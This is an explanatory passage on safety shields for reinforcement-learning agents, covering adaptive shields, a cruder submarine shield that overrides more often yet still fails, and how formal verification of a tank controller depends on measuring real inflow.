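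A designer can start with wide limits and narrow them as data arrive, as the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues do. But in the experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first update usually changed the shield so much that the agent effectively faced a new environment, and its rewards took time to recover.

Extra caution also helps only if it guards against the error that occurs. Georgescu and colleagues tested a cruder shield for the submarine, which used the oxygen level but not the depth. It overrode the agent in 18% of steps, compared with 8% for the original shield, yet the submarine ran out of oxygen in about 99% of episodes.

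Formal construction makes this choice easier because the designer of the tank can change the assumed inflow, recompute the shield in less than a second, and see how much freedom the extra protection removes. With a hand-built controller, someone would have to work out the new limits and check them again. But the designer still has to measure the pressure or inspect the pipes to find out whether 3 litres a second could ever flow through the valve. Without this information, the proof is a poor reason to trust the real tank.
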